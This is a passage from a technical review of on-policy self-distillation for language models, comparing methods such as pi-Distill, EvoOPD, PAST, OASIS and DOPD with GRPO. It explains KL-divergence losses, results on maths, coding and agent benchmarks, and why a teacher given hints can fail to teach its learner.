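In 2022 Zelikman and colleagues published STaR, an earlier method that gives a model the answer during training. When the model fails a question, it tries again with the answer as a hint. If the new reasoning reaches the correct answer, the method trains the model to produce that reasoning without the hint, a step called rationalisation. This resembles behaviour cloning, because the learner copies text that a better-informed version of itself wrote.

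In on-policy self-distillation, the learner writes the text itself. Three papers proposed this in January 2026. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, give the teacher a worked solution. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, give it error feedback, and Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, give it a demonstration of how to respond. The procedure is much the same in all three:

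1. The learner reads the question alone and writes an answer.
2. The training code runs the model over this answer again, with the extra information in the prompt. The teacher writes nothing. At each position in the learner's answer, it gives a probability for every possible next token.
3. An update moves the learner's probabilities towards the teacher's, which stay fixed.

This works like DAgger. Each label is a full set of probabilities, and one pass over the text produces all the labels. Zhao's team uses the frozen starting model as the teacher because this made training more stable, while the other two teams mostly use a moving average of the learner's parameters.

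The loss at each position measures how far the learner's probabilities q are from the teacher's probabilities p. Many papers use the reverse KL divergence, which sums over all tokens v:

reverse KL = Σ_v q(v) log( q(v) / p(v) )

The forward KL divergence swaps the two policies:

forward KL = Σ_v p(v) log( p(v) / q(v) )

Reverse KL is common in the theory, but practice varies. Shenfeld's team derived its method with reverse KL but found that forward KL worked best. Hübotter's team uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric mixture of the two, for stability. Zhao and colleagues compared all three on one small model and one competition with 30 problems. After 50 updates, accuracy had risen from 36.7% to 43.9% with forward KL, 37.5% with reverse KL and 36.9% with Jensen–Shannon.

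### One token's update

In an example from Hübotter's paper, a user asks for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model writes `list(range(1, n + 1))`, and the feedback is "Don't include n." The mistake is the token after `n`, which should have been a closing bracket.

Suppose the learner gives `+` a probability of 90% and `)` a probability of 10%, while the teacher, which has read the feedback, gives them 20% and 80%. The logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the learner's is

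log(0.2 / 0.9) = −1.50 for `+`, and log(0.8 / 0.1) = 2.08 for `)`

The average of these, weighted by the learner's own probabilities, is 0.9 × (−1.50) + 0.1 × 2.08 = −1.15. The reverse KL is the same number with the opposite sign. To reduce it, the update changes each token's score, the number from which the network calculates its probability, in proportion to

q × ( log-ratio − average log-ratio )

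This is 0.9 × (−1.50 + 1.15) = −0.32 for `+` and 0.1 × (2.08 + 1.15) = +0.32 for `)`. If the scores change by exactly these amounts, the probability of `+` falls from 90% to about 83%. With forward KL, the change is p − q, or −0.7 and +0.7, and the probability of `+` falls to 69%. Reverse KL changes the scores less here because it gives little weight to a token that the learner rarely chooses. At most other positions in the answer, the feedback barely changes the teacher's probabilities, so the learner's probabilities hardly change either.

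The user's request did not state whether to leave out n, and the next user may want it included. If both wishes are common, the learner ends up with an average, and the choice of divergence decides which kind. With forward KL it is the ordinary average from the earlier sections. With reverse KL the sum over the possible teachers is smallest when

q(v) is proportional to the product over s of p(v | s)^w(s)

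where w(s) is the share of cases in which the user wants s. This is a geometric average, which favours tokens that no version of the teacher rules out. Suppose a teacher that knows the wish writes the matching function 97% of the time, the other function 1% of the time, and asks the user 2% of the time. If the two wishes are equally common, a learner trained with forward KL asks 2% of the time, and one trained with reverse KL asks about 9% of the time. Neither comes close to asking every time, which would be best if a wrong guess is costly.

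### The first comparisons with reinforcement learning

Self-distillation is usually compared with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm for tasks whose answers a program can check. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same question, and the program marks each one 1 or 0. Every token in an answer then gets the same score, which is the answer's mark minus the group's average. If all the answers are wrong, all the scores are zero and the model learns nothing. Self-distillation gives each token its own score, even when every answer is wrong.

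Zhao's team trained three sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models, on competition mathematics. The table shows average accuracy on three competitions. The "best" columns give the highest accuracy reached during training, but an engineer couldn't know in advance when that peak would occur.

| Parameters | Before training | GRPO, best | Self-distillation, best | Self-distillation after 100 updates |
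|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 37.1% | 37.7% | 43.4% | 42.5% |
| 4 billion | 61.2% | 62.7% | 63.6% | 61.4% |
| 8 billion | 61.8% | 64.0% | 64.8% | 63.4% |

The gain over GRPO is clear only for the smallest model. It is less than one percentage point for the other two, and after 100 updates the self-distilled models are behind GRPO's best. The saving in computation is more convincing, because self-distillation used one answer of at most 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO used eight of up to 16,000. Ordinary supervised training on the same worked solutions lowered accuracy for all three models, which the team attributes to the solutions' concise style.

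Zhao's team also found that the teacher's predictions differed from the learner's most on stylistic words, such as those that connect steps of reasoning, and less on numbers and operators. They limited how much any one token could add to the loss, and without this limit the smallest model's performance collapsed.

Hübotter and colleagues report larger gains over an improved version of GRPO. On programming problems with error messages as feedback, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 reached 48.8% with their method against 41.2% with GRPO, and their method matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers. They also tested questions in science and tool use where the only feedback was right or wrong. When an answer failed, the teacher read a successful answer that the learner had written to the same question. Averaged over two models and five subjects, accuracy was 70.2% against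 66.6% with GRPO. GRPO was still more accurate on biology with both models after five hours of training.

Shenfeld's team compared its method, self-distillation, mainly with supervised training on the demonstrations. Models trained with self-distillation learned new tasks better and forgot less of what they could do before. The teacher's prompt contained a demonstration for the same question it had to answer, and it solved every example in a tool-use test where the model alone solved 42%.

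The procedure's success depends on what the learner already writes. In *Coding Agent Memory Post-Training II*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained agents to keep notes when a task is too long for the model's input. Their teacher was a larger model with the same input as the learner, so it had no privileged information, and the loss scored only the tokens the learner chose. An agent using one earlier note-keeping method completed none of the tasks when trained this way from scratch, but completed 52% after some supervised training on the method's format.

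### π-Distill: training the teacher and the learner together

A model doesn't automatically know how to use a hint. In February 2026, *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* introduced π-Distill, which trains the teacher to use hints while the learner learns from it. The two are the same network, and here the teacher writes all the text during training. Its objective is

teacher's objective = average reward − β × KL( teacher ‖ learner )

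This has the same form as the teacher's objective in student-informed training. The learner's objective uses the same text:

learner's objective = average of ( learner's probability of the text / teacher's probability ) × reward − β × KL( teacher ‖ learner )

The ratio corrects for the teacher having written the text. If the learner would have written a successful attempt with a quarter of the teacher's probability, the attempt counts for a quarter. Failed attempts count too, and push the learner away from them. The two parts combine as

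α × teacher's objective + (1 − α) × learner's objective

Training optimizes only the learner's objective when α = 0 and only the teacher's when α = 1. Even when α = 1, the learner can still improve because it shares all its parameters with the teacher.

The paper also tests a version of on-policy self-distillation in which the learner writes the text and maximises reward minus β times the reverse KL to the teacher. Unlike the January methods, this version includes the reward directly, so the reward can counteract a misleading hint.

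### Results on customer service and travel planning

The tests used τ-Bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers of a shop or an airline, and TravelPlanner, in which it plans a trip under constraints such as dietary rules. The hints came from successful attempts by DeepSeek V3.1, a much larger model (671 billion parameters). They took three forms: the complete tool calls, only the names of the tools, and a summary written by the model being trained. The agents trained on the shop tasks and 45 travel tasks, and the airline tasks tested whether the skills carried over. The table gives success rates for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, averaged over three runs.

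| Training method | Travel | Shop | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 3.4% | 6.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 23.9% | 6.7% |
| Copying DeepSeek's actions, then reinforcement learning | 31.3% | 23.5% | 6.0% |
| Copying its actions and reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 32.3% | 29.1% | 8.0% |
| On-policy self-distillation with reward | 37.5% | 27.3% | 14.0% |
| π-Distill, α = 0 | 40.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% |
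| π-Distill, α = 0.5 | 41.1% | 30.6% | 7.3% |
| π-Distill, α = 1 | 44.1% | 29.7% | 9.3% |

The hardest comparison for π-Distill is with the method that copies both actions and reasoning, because that method had information that π-Distill lacked. On the travel tasks, π-Distill was ahead by 8 to 12 points, depending on α, and almost reached DeepSeek's 45%. On the shop tasks, it led by at most 2 points, less than the variation between the baseline's runs. The airline test has only 50 tasks, and results varied by up to 6 points between runs. The paper's text attributes a 6-point gain there to π-Distill, but in the paper's results self-distillation gained 6 points and the best version of π-Distill gained 4.

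No value of α was best in every case, but α = 0.5 ranked last in only one of 16 combinations of model, task and type of hint. With α = 0, training failed on the travel task when the hint at first made the teacher worse, because the teacher was not trained to use it. With α = 1 and a hint that gave only the tools' names, the teacher and the learner became almost identical early in training, and the teacher learned to ignore the hint.

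The two procedures also worked best with different hints. π-Distill generally did best with hints that changed the model's behaviour little, so that the learner could plausibly have written the teacher's text. Self-distillation usually did best with the complete tool calls, which contain the most information. But on the shop tasks, these hints moved the 8-billion-parameter teacher so far from its learner that they gave the worst result. The paper acknowledges that these comparisons are observational, because the types of hint differ in several ways at once.

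### Why a separate first stage did worse

The π-Distill paper also tests the two-stage order usual for robots, on the shop task with the 8-billion-parameter model. It first trains a teacher on the model's own summaries, then trains the learner on the teacher's successful attempts. This learner did better than one that copied only DeepSeek's actions, but worse than one that copied both its actions and its reasoning.

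The team blames the second stage, which used only successes and so never showed the learner what to avoid. When they replaced it with reinforcement learning on all the teacher's attempts, the two-stage learner outperformed the one that had copied DeepSeek's reasoning. Training the teacher alone with shared parameters, as in π-Distill with α = 1, did better still. With a separate first stage, the engineer also has to guess which version of the teacher to copy, and a teacher that has finished training may write text that the learner would almost never produce. When the team alternated between training the teacher and the learner, the two tended to collapse into the same policy.

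The comparison covers one task and one model, and it differs from the usual robot pipeline, where the learner acts and the teacher labels the states along the learner's path.

### EvoOPD: hints only where the learner went wrong

*EvoOPD* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses hints to improve reinforcement learning and never as a target to copy. The learner writes eight answers to each question without help, and a program marks them. For each wrong answer, a stronger model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, locates the error and writes a hint, which must not contain the final answer or a complete corrected solution.

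The code then runs the learner over its own wrong answer twice, with and without the hint, and compares the probabilities of the tokens in the faulty passage. Let δ be the logarithm of a token's probability with the hint divided by its probability without. If δ is negative enough, the hint makes the learner less likely to repeat the token, and the token's score becomes

new score = A × ( 1 + λ × min(|δ|, κ) / κ )

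where A is the ordinary GRPO score, λ sets the largest possible increase and κ limits the effect of any one token. Suppose two of the eight answers are correct, so that each wrong answer has A = 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. If the hint lowers a token's probability from 60% to 15%, δ is −1.39. With λ = 1 and κ = 2, the score becomes −0.25 × 1.69 = −0.42.

All other tokens keep their ordinary scores, which limits the damage a bad hint can do. It can't turn a wrong answer into a good example or directly make any token more probable. But if all eight answers are wrong, A is zero and the hint has no effect, whereas on-policy self-distillation would still learn from those answers.

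EvoOPD also revises its rules for prompting Gemini, which cover what errors to comment on and how much detail to request. It reviews the rules once before training and eight times during it. Revised rules replace the old ones only if the resulting hints help the current learner correct more of its mistakes on a separate set of questions.

The table gives accuracy without hints, averaged over the test questions. ROPD is another method in which a stronger model supplies text, in this case marking criteria.

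| Method | Maths, 1.7 billion | Maths, 4 billion | Maths, 8 billion | Code, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.8% | 16.5% | 16.4% | 48.3% |
| On-policy self-distillation | 6.9% | 16.0% | 16.3% | 48.7% |
| GRPO | 15.8% | 35.7% | 32.8% | 51.9% |
| ROPD | 22.6% | 38.1% | 45.2% | 49.1% |
| EvoOPD | 25.0% | 40.4% | 46.9% | 53.3% |

EvoOPD scored highest in all six combinations of model size and subject, beating the next best method by an average of 2.1 points in mathematics and 1.3 in code. The formal runs used a single random seed, so leads this small are uncertain, but EvoOPD beat GRPO in mathematics by 5 to 14 points. In tests with the smallest model, accuracy in mathematics was 16.5% without hints, 18.0% with hints that Gemini wrote freely and 20.9% with a fixed list of rules. When the hint only marked the faulty passage and every token in it got the same extra penalty,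 accuracy was 21.4%, against 25.0% for the full method, so the probability comparison helps beyond locating the error. The mathematics run for this model alone used 187 million tokens from Gemini.

In the experiments by Zhu's team, plain self-distillation did not improve on the untrained model in mathematics at any model size, although it had beaten GRPO in Zhao's experiments. One important difference is that Zhao's team tested the models with their long reasoning mode on, while Zhu's team tested them with it off. Zhu's team treats its result as a sign that the method is sensitive to the training recipe and to what the teacher's prompt contains.

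## What language models fail to learn from a better-informed teacher

Zhao's team found that self-distillation from worked solutions improved accuracy in mathematics, but Zhu's team found that it didn't. *PAST* (Feng, Feng and Chen, 2026) proves with a small constructed task that even a teacher that never fails can give its learner nothing to learn from.

The task is to write T bits, each 0 or 1, and a program accepts the string only if all its bits are the same. At first the learner chooses every bit at random. Only two of the 2^T possible strings are acceptable, so the learner succeeds with probability

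2 / 2^T = 2^(1 − T)

For T = 10 this is about 0.2%.

The learner writes a string, and the teacher then reads all of it and recommends its last bit at every position. If the learner wrote 0110100101, the teacher recommends 1 ten times. If the teacher wrote its own string by this rule, it would write ten 1s, so it always succeeds.

At the fourth position the learner can use only its first three bits, here 011. It chooses its last bit independently, so half of the strings that begin with 011 end in 1. The teacher therefore recommends 1 in half of these cases and 0 in the other half. Distillation moves the learner to the teacher's average, a 50% chance of 1, which the learner already has. The same holds at every other position, so training changes nothing and the learner still succeeds 0.2% of the time.

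The task doesn't require hidden information. A learner that chose its first bit at random and then repeated it would always succeed, so the unavoidable shortfall is zero and the imitation gap is 99.8 percentage points. The learner could learn to do this from strings the teacher wrote itself, because every bit in them matches the one before. The teaching fails because the teacher instead labels strings the learner wrote, and its labels on the same opening bits point to different endings.

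Feng and colleagues also prove that the learner improves if the teacher's recommendations, averaged over everything the learner can't see, raise the learner's chance of finishing the answer correctly by itself. In the example, after a first bit of 1, a second 1 keeps success possible and a 0 rules it out. The teacher recommends both equally often, so the gain and the loss cancel.

### Training the teacher on the learner's whole answer

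*PAST* gives the teacher the reference solution and the learner's complete answer, and trains the teacher before each round of distillation. If the answer was correct, the teacher learns to reproduce the learner's next-token probabilities, so that distillation preserves successful behaviour. If the answer was wrong, the teacher writes new answers and learns by GRPO from the program's scores. A small penalty keeps its successful answers close to what the learner might have written. The learner then learns to match the teacher's probabilities at each token of its original answer, as in ordinary self-distillation.

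After 100 updates, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 averaged 48.4% on three mathematics competitions, against 42.8% with ordinary self-distillation, 40.5% with GRPO and 38.6% before training. The gain over ordinary self-distillation has a 95% confidence interval of 2.6 to 8.3 points, based on three runs. Showing the teacher the learner's answer without training the teacher gave 43.4%, and training the teacher without showing it that answer gave 42.9%, so the gain depends on doing both.

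The result is less convincing for the 4-billion-parameter model. A single run raised its average from 47.7% to 48.5% but lowered its score on one competition. Two other teams measured the untrained model at 59% to 60% on the same three competitions, so this test probably ran under different conditions.

### Where the reference solution helps the teacher

Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, measured how much a reference solution helps a model rescue an answer. They took answers that learners had written during self-distillation, cut them off at points between 10% and 90% of their length, and had the untrained model continue them. The table shows how often the continuation reached the correct answer.

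| Added to the prompt | Failed answers, 1.7 billion | Failed answers, 4 billion | Correct answers, 1.7 billion | Correct answers, 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reference solution | 77% | 67% | 99% | 99% |
| Final answer only | 61% | 59% | 98% | 98% |
| Solution to another problem | 32% | 37% | 91% | 93% |
| Empty reference block | 37% | 41% | 94% | 96% |
| Nothing, as for the learner | 37% | 50% | 95% | 97% |

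The teacher gained no advantage from an empty block or an unrelated solution, so its advantage comes from the content of the real solution. That advantage is large only on answers that failed, and most of the training happens on those. In the smaller model's training, 72% of the learner's answers never reached a correct result.

Many of these answers were unfinished rather than wrong, since 62% of all answers hit the 1,024-token limit. This helps explain why the learner corrected 37% of its failed answers when allowed up to 2,048 more tokens.

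The paper proves the averaging result for this setting, but only while the learner can't work out the solution for itself. The proof also leaves out the limit that engineers put on each token's contribution to the loss.

In the team's main comparison, the gain from ordinary self-distillation shrank from 3.1 points at 1.7 billion parameters to 2.0 at 4 billion and 0.1 at 8 billion. Their remedy, OASIS, keeps the loss but changes the text it applies to. The learner writes eight answers to each problem, and training uses the shortest correct one. The teacher usually reads one of the learner's failed attempts instead of a reference solution. OASIS gained 3.6, 3.8 and 3.2 points at the three sizes, though the learner generated about 16 times as many tokens.

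Short training probably explains part of the decline with size. In a second comparison, ordinary self-distillation, trained on four times as many problems, reached 64.8% at 8 billion parameters, about 2 points above the untrained model. OASIS reached 65.8% at that size, and the two methods were level at 4 billion. Most of these figures come from one training run each.

### Why entropy rises in one study and collapses in another

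Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the next token. It is 0 if the model is certain and 0.69 if it is split evenly between two tokens. Averaging a teacher's predictions over different solutions tends to raise it. If one solution leads the teacher to favour a token by 90% to 10% and another leads it to favour the alternative by the same margin, each prediction has an entropy of 0.33, but their average has an entropy of 0.69.

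Hossain and colleagues found that the 1.7-billion-parameter learner's entropy rose from 0.40 to 0.70 over 100 updates of ordinary self-distillation. With OASIS it also rose, from 0.25 to 0.49, even though the OASIS teacher had little useful information that the learner lacked, so missing information can't be the only cause of the rise.

The limit on each token's contribution to the loss is another possible cause. Suppose the learner gives three tokens probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%, and the teacher gives them 10%, 10% and 80%. The third token's term in the loss is 0.8 × log 8 = 1.66, far above the limit of 0.05, so the loss replaces it with a constant and the teacher's pull towards that token disappears. A small update to the tokens' scores then raises the second token's probability more than five times as fast as the third's, although the teacher and learner already agreed on the second.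 In the team's measurements, the limit removed at least 94% of the terms that pull the learner towards the teacher's preferred tokens.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DOPD*, distilled an 8-billion-parameter teacher into a 1.7-billion-parameter learner, giving step-by-step hints to the teacher, the learner, or both. When only one had the hints, the learner improved faster than usual at first, then lost performance as its entropy collapsed. When both had them, the learner improved less than it did with no hints.

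The two findings can both be right. The average is at least as uncertain as the teachers that make it up, but it may still be more certain than the learner was at the start. Entropy falls wherever every possible hint makes the teacher more confident in the same tokens. The loss matters too, because reverse KL, which is common in distillation from larger models, concentrates on tokens that no version of the teacher rules out. The studies also differ in teacher size and training length, and neither varied these separately to explain the difference in findings.

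A model with higher entropy doesn't always produce more varied solutions. *One Symptom, Three Levers* reports an experiment by Nicolicioiu and colleagues in which self-distillation raised the success rate of a single attempt from 71.9% to 73.4% but lowered the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeded from 83.6% to 78.5%. The self-distilled model had higher entropy than a model trained with GRPO, yet its solutions were less varied.

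### Separating missing skill from missing information

A larger teacher with a hint can outperform its learner because it is more skilled or because it has the hint. Yu's team estimates the difference in skill by giving the same hint to a second copy of the learner and comparing that copy with the teacher. If the teacher assigns a token 80% probability and the hinted copy assigns it 20%, the hint can't explain the difference, because both models have it. If both copy a number from the hint and assign it 95%, little of the teacher's advantage comes from skill.

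The team's method, DOPD, trains the learner at full strength on tokens of the first kind. On tokens to which both models assign high probability, the learner follows the teacher with a weight of 0.6. It follows the hinted copy instead where that copy is clearly more confident than the teacher (weight 0.6) or where both have low confidence (weight 0.3).

The learner's average score across eight tests of general knowledge, reasoning and coding rose from 39.1 to 51.4. Ordinary distillation without hints raised it to 43.9, and the teacher scored 52.8 without hints. The method still trains the learner towards probabilities that depend on the hint, so it reduces the problem without removing it. It also requires hints, which GPT-5.4 wrote in this case.

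### Reasoning models that stop reconsidering

Some models write out long reasoning before they answer, trying approaches, checking steps and backtracking. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) trained five such models by self-distillation from full solutions. All five got worse on the three competitions, by 0.8 to 6.4 points.

A comparison on the smallest model suggests that giving the teacher the solution caused the loss in accuracy. The model's accuracy was 37.2% before training and 39.2% after distillation from an 8-billion-parameter teacher without extra information. Accuracy fell to 35.0% when the same teacher also had the solution, and to 30.8% when the model taught itself with the solution. Training limited answers to 4,096 tokens in all three cases, so the limit alone can't explain the loss.

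The damage appeared when the models were allowed to write long answers. With a limit of up to 8,000 tokens per answer, the self-distilled models did about as well as before or better. With 32,000 or more, they matched or fell below their starting accuracy, and their answers were much shorter. A model with the solution in its prompt also wrote short answers but stayed accurate, so the learner picked up its brevity more reliably than its accuracy.

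Kaur's team then counted "forks", positions where the most probable token has a probability below 25%. In the 4-billion-parameter reasoning model, putting a full solution in the teacher's prompt cut the median share of forks from 8.3% to 3.5%. In a model trained to answer directly, the share stayed near 6%. The larger teacher's labels encouraged words such as "wait" where the learner reconsidered a step, but discouraged them when the teacher's prompt included the solution. The trained models used fewer words expressing checking, doubt and backtracking, even after accounting for their shorter answers.

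The averaging result explains how this can happen. Suppose a model at a doubtful step writes "wait" 20% of the time, and a teacher writes it 2% of the time whichever solution is in its prompt. The average over all possible solutions is still 2%. Reconsidering then disappears for the same reason that listening does in the tiger problem.

### Which extra information does harm

*One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review, argues that privileged information is riskier the more it presupposes the solution. From most to least risky, it ranks the final answer, the worked solution, the full chain of reasoning, a plan, a list of marking criteria, and feedback on errors, though it calls this ranking only partly supported. Its test comes from robotics, where extra information is safe if the learner can reconstruct it from its own observations.

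Yu's team provides the best support, having varied the teacher's extra information within DOPD. C-Eval is a set of Chinese exam questions, and LiveBench is a mixed test.

| Extra information | C-Eval | LiveBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.0 | 39.4 |
| Final answer | 59.5 | 36.7 |
| Steps with the working carried out | 63.1 | 38.9 |
| Summary of the hints | 65.8 | 43.6 |
| Steps without the working | 71.3 | 49.8 |

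The untrained learner scored 60.4 and 35.4, so training with a teacher that had the final answer slightly lowered its C-Eval score. Hints that described the steps but left the work to the learner helped most.

Kaur and colleagues found the opposite order at the top of the ranking, with the final answer alone doing less harm to their reasoning models than the full solution. The recovery test is consistent with this, since the full solution gave the teacher a larger lead over the learner than the answer did. The difference may arise because Yu's teacher was a larger model and both of Yu's models ran with their long reasoning switched off.

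The review also describes work by Kara and Ersoy in which a critic model rewrote only the wrong steps of the learner's answer. The learner was 5.3 points more accurate when its teacher read this critique than when its teacher read the reference solution. Reading the solution changed the teacher's probabilities throughout the answer, even at correct steps, while reading the critique changed them mainly at the mistakes.

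Another remedy in the review limits how much the full solution affects the learner's target. The method starts with the token probabilities the teacher gives after seeing only half of the solution's reasoning, then adds 60% of the change that comes from seeing the whole solution. If a token has a probability of 30% with half the reasoning and 80% with the whole solution, the learner's target is 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 60%.

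### Why the same method gained in some studies and lost in others

Four teams ran ordinary self-distillation from worked solutions on Qwen3 models and tested them on the same three competitions. The table shows the change in average accuracy, in percentage points, after training.

| Team | Parameters | Answers used in training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 1.7 billion | Up to 1,024 tokens | +5.4 |
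| Zhao and colleagues | 8 billion | Up to 1,024 tokens | +1.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 1.7 billion | Up to 1,024 tokens, long reasoning off | +3.1 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 8 billion | Up to 1,024 tokens, long reasoning off | +0.1 |
| Feng and colleagues | 1.7 billion | Long reasoning on | +4.2 |
| Kaur and colleagues | 1.7 billion | Up to 4,096 tokens, long reasoning on | −6.4 |
| Kaur and colleagues | 8 billion | Up to 4,096 tokens, long reasoning on | −5.7 |
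| Kaur and colleagues | 4 billion | Long reasoning off | −0.1 |

The cleanest comparison comes from Kaur's study. The 4-billion-parameter model kept its accuracy when long reasoning was off during training and on during testing, but lost 5.9 points when long reasoning was on for both. Self-distillation seems to do the most damage when the text it corrects contains the kind of searching the model relies on later.

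That can't be the whole explanation, because Feng's team trained the smallest model in its reasoning mode and it still improved. Their run had 100 updates and used forward KL. Kaur's had about 230, estimated from its 15,000 problems and batches of 64, and used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Yu's team saw the harm appear late in training, so run length may matter, but none of these experiments tested it on its own.

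Small differences in the table mean little. Each competition has about 30 problems, so one problem is worth about 3 points on that competition, and according to the review, even random training signals have raised scores on Qwen models.

The larger gains on programming that Hübotter's team reported came from error messages. A message such as "division by zero" describes a mistake that the learner could have found by checking its own code, so learning to check can make up for not seeing the message. In mathematics, a teacher that sees the full solution can also skip search that the learner still has to do.

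### Agents that don't look things up

A customer-service agent can't work out a customer's order number by reasoning alone. Suppose the teacher's prompt contains the number, and the teacher uses the look-up tool 5% of the time and otherwise writes the number straight away. A learner that copied these proportions without having the number in its prompt would look it up 5% of the time and make one up the other 95%.

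Reverse KL could prevent this, as long as the teacher still uses the tool occasionally. Suppose the number's first digit is equally likely to be any of ten, and the teacher gives each wrong digit a probability of one in a million. The learner's best policy under reverse KL is to use the tool more than 99% of the time, because looking up the number is the only action to which the teacher gives a reasonable probability whatever the digit is.

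The claim that agents fail in this way is inferred from the averaging result and from experiments on text. Yu's tests include one of tool use, but none of the studies above measured whether an agent stopped searching, checking with a tool or asking. The nearest evidence is the loss of checking and backtracking in Kaur's reasoning models. π-Distill's gains in customer service don't show whether agents lose these habits either, because its hints listed the tool calls, including the look-ups. A direct test would count how often an agent uses its look-up tool before and after it learns from a teacher that already has the number.
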